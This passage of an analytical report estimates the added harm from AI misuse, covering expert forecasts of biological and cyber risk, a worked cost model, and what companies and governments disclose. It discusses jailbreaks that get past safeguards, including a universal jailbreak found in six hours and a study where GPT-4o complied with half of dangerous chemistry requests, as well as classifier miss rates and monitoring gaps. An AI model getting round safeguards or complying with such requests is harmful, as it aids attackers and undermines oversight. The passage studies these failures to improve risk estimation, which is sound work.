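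The AI figures in the table also come from simulated experts. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted estimated only this ransomware attack. For the other eight attacks and for the table, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware attack, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total damage than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

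AI raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine attacks and lowered it in two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Those two estimates fell partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which cut off some of the very high values and lowered the average. The decreases therefore don't show that AI makes those attacks less harmful.

The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI, so b is 1, and that companies do not improve their defences. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the chance of getting past the safeguards as they improve. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and consider the models more useful for comparing risks.

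### Asking about each step or about the outcome

Critics of these models doubt that two hacking benchmarks provide much evidence about many of the steps. In the ransomware model, for example, Murray and colleagues used Cybench to estimate how AI would affect ransom negotiations. They chose it because it contains cryptography puzzles, and good encryption might strengthen a criminal's bargaining position. They acknowledge that neither benchmark suits this step and that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either.

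The critics also question the value of splitting up the attack. Experts given a detailed description of a new AI model might do just as well estimating the likely annual damage directly. They could then take into account two effects that a model leaves out when it treats its inputs as independent: profitable attacks attract more criminals, and companies spend more on security as their losses grow.

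The modellers agree that relying on two benchmarks is probably their main limitation, and they are working to add evidence such as cyber ranges and incident records. But they defend the narrow questions because experts told them these were easier to reason about, and because experts who answer a broad question may each imagine a different attack. Splitting the attack into steps also shows which ones AI affects most, which can help defenders decide what to protect. The modellers concede that they may lose this advantage when they combine the answers. They have not yet compared the two approaches or checked their models against real incidents.

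The critics reply that if experts agree about each step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together. The model then doesn't show that disagreement, because the modeller has chosen the structure. This is a good reason not to rely on a staged model alone for the size of the risk, but it is still more useful than a single number for finding the steps where AI helps attackers most. Asking the same experts about both the steps and the total would take little work compared with building the model, and a large gap between the answers would be a sign that the model had left out something important.

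### Forecasts of biological risk

For biological risk, researchers have relied more on asking people to forecast the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change under various conditions.

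| Condition | Median expert estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The experts forecast that the safeguards and screening would remove about 90% of the increase they expected from AI. An outsider can't credit all of that reduction to AI companies, because the forecast also assumes that companies selling synthetic DNA must check their customers and orders. The AI safeguards are protections against jailbreaks and a requirement that the most capable models be closed. Developers now regularly release capable open-weight models, so the 0.4% forecast assumes much stricter rules than today's.

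The conditional estimates are also hard to reconcile with one another. The median risk estimate is slightly lower if AI enables half of all non-experts to make a virus than if it does well on a written test, even though the first would be far more dangerous. Some experts may have taken the test score as a sign that AI had become more capable in general. The difference may also just reflect how hard it is to estimate such small probabilities consistently.

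Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now outperform human experts on the test.

After that result, Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters later in 2025, in connection with the Active Site laboratory trial. The median estimate of the risk was still 0.3%, not 1.5%. The surveys are not strictly comparable, because the participants were different and the later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, people seem to predict poorly how much future evidence will change their beliefs.

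The forecasters in the second survey also disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. A quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks, so even an accurate forecast would overstate the risk from misuse alone.

After the trial found no significant benefit from AI, 65 people took a follow-up survey. Of these, 26 lowered their risk estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked about hypothetical trials. If 25% of people with AI completed the laboratory tasks and only 5% of those without it did, the median estimate would rise to 0.7%. So a fivefold effect in the laboratory would raise the forecast risk only about twofold, presumably because laboratory skill is one of several obstacles. The forecasters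 did not expect such a result soon, and their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% for a 2026 trial and 11% for a 2030 trial.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases with expert estimates in a simple model. If AI raised the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the modeled annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Eleven reviewers gave similar median estimates. The 1.0% applies only if AI gives that much help, which the Active Site trial did not find.

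### Predictions about the first major attack

A forecast of a 0.3% yearly chance of an epidemic is almost impossible to check, because someone who forecast 0.003% would also expect no epidemic in 2028. Predictions about how an attack will happen can be easier to judge. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur.

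Such predictions are useful for deciding which combinations of actor, model and harm to estimate, but they don't supply a value for A or b. Nobody can score them until an attack has happened and people agree that AI enabled it, and that agreement would be hard to reach in a case like the Las Vegas bombing.

### A worked example

An outsider can make a rough estimate with the formula A × b × g × H. The inputs here are all invented, and they describe novices and well-funded groups using a new hosted model to steal company data for extortion.

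For novices, the central values give $2 million of added harm per year. In the last column, one input changes at a time and the others stay at their central values.

| Invented input for novices | Central value | Plausible range | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, attempts per year | 1,000 | 100 to 10,000 | $0.2 million to $20 million |
| b, chance of getting past safeguards | 10% | 2% to 50% | $0.4 million to $10 million |
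| g, gain in chance of success | 2 points | 0.5 to 8 points | $0.5 million to $8 million |
| H, harm per success | $1 million | $0.5 million to $2 million | $1 million to $4 million |

The number of attempts, A, adds the most uncertainty. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low by the same factor, the combined range is about $80,000 to $49 million. Knowing A exactly would narrow it to about $210,000 to $19 million, and knowing b exactly would narrow it only to about $125,000 to $32 million.

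For well-funded groups, the central values give $35 million.

| Invented input for well-funded groups | Central value | Plausible range | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, attempts per year | 50 | 20 to 125 | $14 million to $88 million |
| b, chance of getting past safeguards | 70% | 50% to 100% | $25 million to $50 million |
| g, gain in chance of success | 10 points | 2.5 to 40 points | $8.8 million to $140 million |
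| H, harm per success | $10 million | $5 million to $20 million | $18 million to $70 million |

Most of the uncertainty here comes from g, because these groups are easier to count and most of them will get past the safeguards anyway. A trial with skilled hackers would therefore improve this estimate more than another round of red-teaming.

#### Adding a jailbreak found in six hours

Now suppose a government tester announces that one of its experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours, as AISI's experts did with GPT-5.5. To keep the calculation simple, assume that the safeguards are either weak, so that an expert needs 10 hours on average, or strong, so that an expert needs 1,000. Before the news, the two are equally likely. If experts find jailbreaks at a constant rate and need m hours on average, the likelihood of a first success at six hours is proportional to

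(1/m) × e^(−6/m)

This is 0.055 for weak safeguards and 0.00099 for strong ones, a ratio of about 55. The news therefore raises the probability that the safeguards are weak from 50% to 98%.

If a well-funded group could spend 500 hours of expert work on a jailbreak, it would almost certainly succeed against weak safeguards and have a 39% chance against strong ones. Novices mostly depend on jailbreaks that other people share, so their assumed chance of success is 15% against weak safeguards and 5% against strong ones.

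| Actor | b before the news | b after | Added harm before | Added harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10% | 15% | $2 million | $3 million |
| Well-funded groups | 70% | 99% | $35 million | $49 million |

Both estimates rise by less than half. For the well-funded groups, b was already so high that no jailbreak could raise the estimate above $50 million. The tester may have had information about the safeguards that a real group lacks, but even a group that worked ten times as slowly would have a 99% chance of getting past weak safeguards in 500 hours.

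For novices, it matters much more whether the jailbreak becomes public. If it leaked before the developer fixed it and raised b to 50%, the estimate for novices would rise to $10 million, five times the original figure. If the developer fixed it first, b for novices might fall back to 10% or lower, while a well-funded group could look for another jailbreak. If an equally capable open-weight model were already available, g would be close to zero and the news would hardly matter for either group.

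After the announcement, b is almost completely known for the well-funded groups, but the uncertainty about harm has barely shrunk because nobody has learned anything new about g. The 90% range for harm from these groups, calculated in the same way as for novices, was about $6 million to $220 million before the announcement and is about $8 million to $300 million after it.

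## What public information cannot show

Outsiders lack some of the numbers they need to calculate A × b × g × H. Companies and governments hold some of these, such as traffic volumes and classifier miss rates, and could publish them. Only attackers know other facts, such as which jailbreaks they are saving for later. Nobody knows how many attacks would have happened if a model had never been released. More openness from companies would reveal little of what attackers keep secret, and it would not supply that number.

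### Different answers that fit the same data

A quantity is not identifiable if two different values would produce the same published data. Suppose a company reports that ten people got past its safeguards last year. A thousand attempts with a 1% chance of success would produce about ten breaches, and so would 20 attempts with a 50% chance. A reader cannot tell from the report whether the safeguards are strong or the attackers are few.

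The 832 banned accounts in the hacking study by Guru and colleagues raise the same problem. If Anthropic bans every offending account it detects, then

accounts in the study = offending accounts × detection rate × share of banned accounts included

The study's 832 accounts are only a subset of those banned for hacking, and the size of the full set is not public. Even if the study had included every such ban, the estimated number of offending accounts would be 1,040 at an 80% detection rate and 16,640 at a 5% rate.

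| Detection rate | Offending accounts if the study includes all bans | If it includes half | If it includes a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,040 | 2,080 | 10,400 |
| 20% | 4,160 | 8,320 | 41,600 |
| 5% | 16,640 | 33,280 | 166,400 |

The largest number in the table is 160 times the smallest, and every number in the table fits the published figure exactly. Chance alone would make a count of 832 vary by only about 7% in either direction. Ten more years of such counts would reduce that variation but would not narrow the 160-fold range.

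Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, without a breakdown by reason. The total covers any breach of the company's policies or terms, including use from a country it does not serve. If one ban in 10,000 was for hacking, there were 1,140 such bans, and if one in 100 was, there were 114,000.

Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same period, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans. The true share of mistaken bans could be much higher than 0.4%, since many innocent users probably open another account or switch to a competitor instead of appealing.

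An outside body could measure the detection rate by planting test accounts. Suppose it runs 200 accounts that behave like hackers, without telling the company which ones they are, and the company bans 60. The detection rate for such accounts is about 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 36%. If the study had included every ban, the 832 accounts would imply 2,300 to 3,500 offenders, a far narrower range than before. The main weakness is that real attackers may hide better than testers do. The Government Accountability Office's covert tests, which led to some account suspensions, suggest that the approach is practical. Private researchers would need legal protection to try it, and Goldstein and Sastry cite a proposal for such protection.

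### Why two lists of cases do not reveal the rest

Biologists have a way to count animals they never see, called capture-recapture. They catch and mark 100 fish, put them back, and later catch 50. If five of the 50 have marks, then the first catch probably contained about a tenth of all the fish, so the lake holds about 1,000:

estimated total = first catch × second catch ÷ number in both

Researchers could apply the same formula to misuse, but the estimate may be unreliable. If an AI company lists 100 operations, a security firm lists 50, and five appear on both lists, the formula again gives 1,000.

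The method only works if being on one list does not make a case more likely to be on the other. Misuse lists often fail this condition, because Anthropic passes information about its cases to authorities and other companies, and incident databases draw on much of the same news. If tips raised the overlap from five cases to 25, the formula would give 200 operations instead of 1,000.

Failing to match cases raises the estimate. If an analyst recognised only one of the five shared cases, the estimate would be 5,000. Matching is difficult because Guru and colleagues anonymised their accounts and each company uses its own names for the groups it tracks. In July 2026, Microsoft described a method of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi under the name CaptiveCrunch. Two months later, Anthropic described the same method in its main espionage case, where it calls the group GTG-20006. Readers can connect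 the two reports because Anthropic's mentions Microsoft's, but most cases include no such reference.

These two errors do not predictably cancel out, so the result could be far too high or far too low. The formula also does not cover operations that could never appear on one of the lists. For example, someone who runs an open-weight model at home will not be in any AI company's records, however many an analyst compares.

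Companies could solve part of this by giving a trusted third party coded identifiers for their cases and noting which began with a tip. The third party could then match cases across companies and set aside those that began with a tip. That would improve estimates of misuse on hosted models, though the most conspicuous operations would still be the most likely to appear on every company's list.

### What companies hold back

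Companies know how many requests they receive, how often their classifiers block one, what score triggers a block, and which jailbreaks researchers have reported. They are much less certain of the classifiers' miss rate on real traffic, because they can't count misses they haven't noticed. The published catch rates come from test sets.

A company could estimate the miss rate by reviewing a random sample of requests that its classifiers let through. If ten requests in a million are dangerous and the classifiers catch eight, a reviewer would have to read about a million unflagged requests to find the other two. Another AI model could do most of the reading, but a person would still have to examine ordinary users' private conversations to confirm what it found.

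Even when a company publishes a conclusion, the wording can be consistent with most of the estimated range. Anthropic wrote in June that an unsafeguarded Claude Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In the worked example, g for well-funded groups was between 2.5 and 40 percentage points, and any value in the upper part of that range would fit Anthropic's statement. The thresholds used to reach such conclusions also change. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's trigger for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. A model can therefore become more dangerous and still stay below the threshold.

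Outsiders can check a company's reasoning, but they can't regrade a model's answers in an exercise if they have only the published summary. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* checked Anthropic's reasoning for concluding that Claude Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The review found that the conclusion rests mostly on exercises in which people judged the model's ideas and advice to be inadequate.

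Outsiders who lack access to unprotected models sometimes ask harmless questions about related knowledge instead. In 2025, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* tested several models on chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger their filters, then turned the questions into dangerous requests to see whether the models complied. OpenAI's GPT-4o did well on the test and complied with half of the requests. These results give a rough idea of both knowledge and safeguards, but a score on chemistry questions is a poor estimate of g.

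#### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports are among the most detailed accounts any developer publishes of its own failures. The August edition disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological classifiers had not run on its human feedback platforms, which contractors use to rate and test models. According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, and many of the vendors that vetted them could not have screened out even a fairly unskilled attacker.

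The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging of flagged requests, so for those eleven months Anthropic did not know how many requests had been flagged. It still had the raw transcripts, and it later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every human message for harmful biology. Of the 1,197 transcripts the search flagged, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though the search could have missed some.

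Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. But it wrote that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. The February report did not cover the human feedback platforms, so an outsider reading it would have found no sign of the problem.

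Anthropic removed one incident entirely from the August report. Before publication, it gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked whether the draft omitted or redacted too much. The model's review rated that incident among the most informative about alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract version. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. The redaction probably matters little for misuse estimates, since the incident concerned the model's own behaviour, but readers know about its importance only because Anthropic chose to publish the review.

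Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) gives two general reasons for redactions: the text would help people misuse models, or it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. The first is a strong reason to withhold a working attack, or a classifier's exact threshold, which an attacker could use to adjust requests until they fell just below it. The second is harder to accept on trust, because the company that bears the commercial cost also judges the public benefit.

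Outsiders can check redactions by reading the redacted text. The evaluator METR saw all of it for the 2025 report, and Anthropic asked METR whether the redactions were appropriate. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers read five passages missing from the public version of the February report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. They also tried to mark which of their conclusions drew on evidence the public can't see. That review was about AI doing AI research, but the same arrangement would suit the sections on misuse.

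Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the August report makes him moderately more optimistic, provided that Anthropic is "not silently omitting the worst of it". That condition applies even more to companies that publish less. The Next Web notes that no rival has released anything comparable about its safeguards. A company with no failures would have the same public record as one that never looked for any, so it would be a mistake to count Anthropic's candour as evidence that its safeguards are worse.

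### Records that companies do not keep

Some business customers have contracts under which an AI company retains none of their data. Hospitals and law firms, for example, have reason to want this because they handle confidential information. But if one of these customers misuses the model, or a thief steals its access key, the company may have no records to investigate. The company could not fill this gap by publishing more, because the data no longer exist.

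Anthropic decided that this was too risky for its most capable models and made 30 days of retention a condition of using Fable 5. Many businesses declined to use the model as a result. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, refused to run its verified tests because it didn't want to expose its private questions. A retention rule can therefore reduce outside testing even as it improves misuse detection. Investigators who learn of an attack 60 days later may also find that the conversations are gone, unless something flagged them at the time.

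As a compromise, companies could delete the conversations but keep monthly counts of the requests each classifier blocked on each model. These totals would reveal almost nothing about a customer. They would not help to reconstruct an attack, but they would show whether blocked requests were rising.

### The secret US testing framework

Governments test models too, and the US government has become less open about its results. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes a June 2026 executive order that told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark for AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release. That month, officials told CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to pause its public reports while the order took effect, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing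 Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause evidently had exceptions, because CAISI and its British counterpart published their results on the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July.

The White House finished the framework around the start of August but has not published it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, excludes open models, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists other things outsiders do not know, including who has seen the framework and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

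The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the documents on 7 August and then sued. In September it agreed to narrow its request, but the administration still refused to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's letter of 30 October. It lists 30 records with 60 pages in total, and the government is withholding every page:

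- the framework itself, which is seven pages long
- a seven-page draft of an executive order, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies that identify "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before release

The government's grounds for withholding information include national security, confidential business information and the privacy of internal legal advice. It has a good case for withholding the partner list, because the list would show anyone who wanted to steal access to a powerful unreleased model which organisations already have it, and because the names come from customer lists that companies supplied in confidence. It also has a good case for keeping the benchmark's tasks secret, because developers could train on them and attackers could learn which weaknesses the agencies worry about most.

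The case for withholding all seven pages of the framework looks weaker, though outsiders cannot be sure without reading them. Publishing a definition of which models the government reviews would not obviously help an attacker. Without that definition, if officials say nothing about a new model, they may have tested it and found little, found a serious problem that the developer then fixed, or never tested it. Publishing the name of each model tested, the date and a broad result would distinguish these cases.

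### What only attackers know

Goldstein and Sastry note that attackers' skills, resources and intentions are hard to establish. A company can see that someone asked for phishing emails, but a criminal and a security trainer may send the same request. Public information also doesn't show which jailbreaks attackers are holding back or what they do with downloaded models on their own machines.

Police could learn more about downloaded models by routinely checking seized computers for them. Suppose they examined 400 computers seized in fraud cases, whether or not anyone suspected AI use, and found an open-weight model on 20. The share would be 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 8%. The figure would cover only fraudsters who were caught, and a model on a computer does not prove that its owner used it for fraud. The figure would still be much better evidence than download counts.

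A jailbreak leaves no trace until someone uses or reports it. When a researcher reports a new one, the company can search its stored requests for earlier uses. If it finds that someone had been using the technique for weeks, outsiders would learn something about how long secret jailbreaks survive. Finding nothing would be weaker evidence, since an attacker might have known the technique and been saving it. Bounties can also bring in reports of some unused jailbreaks, at least from people willing to sell them to the developer.

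### What would have happened without the model

Even with an attacker's complete chat history and a full confession, investigators can't observe the same person attempting the same attack without the chatbot. Trials with human users avoid this problem by comparing groups with and without a chatbot, but a group average doesn't show how much the chatbot helped a particular attacker.

In the earlier example of a trial, 30% of people succeed with the model and 20% without it. If the model never makes anyone do worse, a third of the successes with the model depended on it, because the other two thirds would have happened anyway. But if it also misleads some people who would have succeeded alone, more than a third of the successes depended on it, and possibly all of them. The trial's results would be the same in both cases. This uncertainty matters less for estimating total harm, which only requires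 the average gain, than for determining whether AI caused a particular attack, as in a court case or an incident database.

The bigger difficulty in estimating total harm is that a new model also changes the number of attempts and how well defenders protect themselves. No trial can measure how much harm would have occurred in 2026 without GPT-6 Astra. Researchers can look for natural comparisons, such as a country where a model arrived months late, but people there can get around regional restrictions, and attackers elsewhere can still target the country.

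### What four quiet years rule out

No AI-enabled attack with mass casualties has become public in the four years since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By the 3/T rule from the section on testing safeguards, this rules out an average rate above 0.75 attacks a year, or one every 16 months, with 95% confidence.

This rules out the most alarming possibility. If a thousand people a year had made serious attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, there would have been about 40 such attacks by now. Either serious attempts are rare or success is very unlikely even with AI's help, and probably both are true.

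Four years without an attack is far too short a record to distinguish between the rates that experts argue about. If the true rate were 10% a year, there would still be a 67% chance of no attacks in four years. Someone who initially thought 10% and 0.3% were equally likely should now put the chance of the higher rate at about 40%. Ruling out rates above 0.3% would take a thousand years without an attack, assuming that nothing changed.

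Models change every few months, so the record of older models is weak evidence about the newest. By 5 December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra's system card had been public for 18 days. On their own, 18 days without an attack rule out only rates above about 61 attacks a year. An attack that takes months to prepare could not have happened yet.

The public record may omit attacks that police stopped in secret or never connected to AI. Analysts could learn more from counts of failed and disrupted plots than from waiting for a catastrophe, because such plots are more common. If authorities published how far each plot got, analysts could estimate the chance of a plot passing each stage, although the estimates would still leave out plots that nobody discovered.

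### Access and disclosures that would help

Outside evaluators can see some of what the public can't. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common scale for how much access these evaluators get.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the answers | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
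| AL2 | Limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Full view of the internals, and the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

Results also depend on how long evaluators have. AISI and the evaluator Apollo had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the longest evaluations take more than 20 working days. With more time and information, evaluators can correct errors in both directions. They can fix a broken test, find an ability that a quick test missed, and check whether a company published only its most favourable runs.

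Giving evaluators deeper access has drawbacks. An evaluator could leak a way past the safeguards or use an unprotected model in an attack. Some internal data would help a competitor work out a model's design, and the company has to take staff off other work to supervise the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and document rooms on the company's premises. Some privacy technology could allow deeper testing without revealing secrets, but it is still slow and awkward to use on the largest models.

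Their scale covers tests of dangerous capabilities, so it would mostly improve estimates of g. Estimates of A and b would need access to something closer to a company's accounts: samples of traffic, records of bans and the history of reported jailbreaks. Different gaps call for different remedies:

| Missing quantity | Who knows it | What would narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests by model and topic | Companies | Rounded monthly totals |
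| Bans for hacking, fraud or weapons | Companies | A breakdown of total bans by reason |
| Detection rate | Nobody yet | Planted test accounts run by an outside body |
| Classifier miss rates and thresholds | Companies, in part | Broad ranges for the public, with exact figures and samples of traffic for auditors |
| Results without safeguards | Companies and some government testers | Scores in system cards, and unprotected versions for independent evaluators |
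| Reported jailbreaks | Companies | Dates, severity and time to fix, without the prompts |
| Classified test results | Governments | Names of tested models, dates and a broad result |
| Attackers' intentions | Attackers | Court records and interviews with convicted offenders |
| Private use of downloaded models | Attackers | Routine checks of seized computers |
| Unused jailbreaks | Attackers | Bounties, and searches of stored requests after each new report |
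| What would have happened without the model | Nobody | Trials with control groups, repeated for new models |
| The rate of very rare attacks | Nobody | Counts of failed and disrupted plots, by stage reached |

Giving an evaluator access to a model does not help the public much if the evaluator can't discuss the results. Goldstein and Sastry worry that confidentiality agreements could deter testers from speaking up when a company misrepresents their findings. An agreement could keep attack details secret and still let evaluators publish how long the test took, what access they had, and whether they agree with the company's conclusion. The company and the evaluator would have to settle those terms before testing starts, while neither knows whether the results will be embarrassing.
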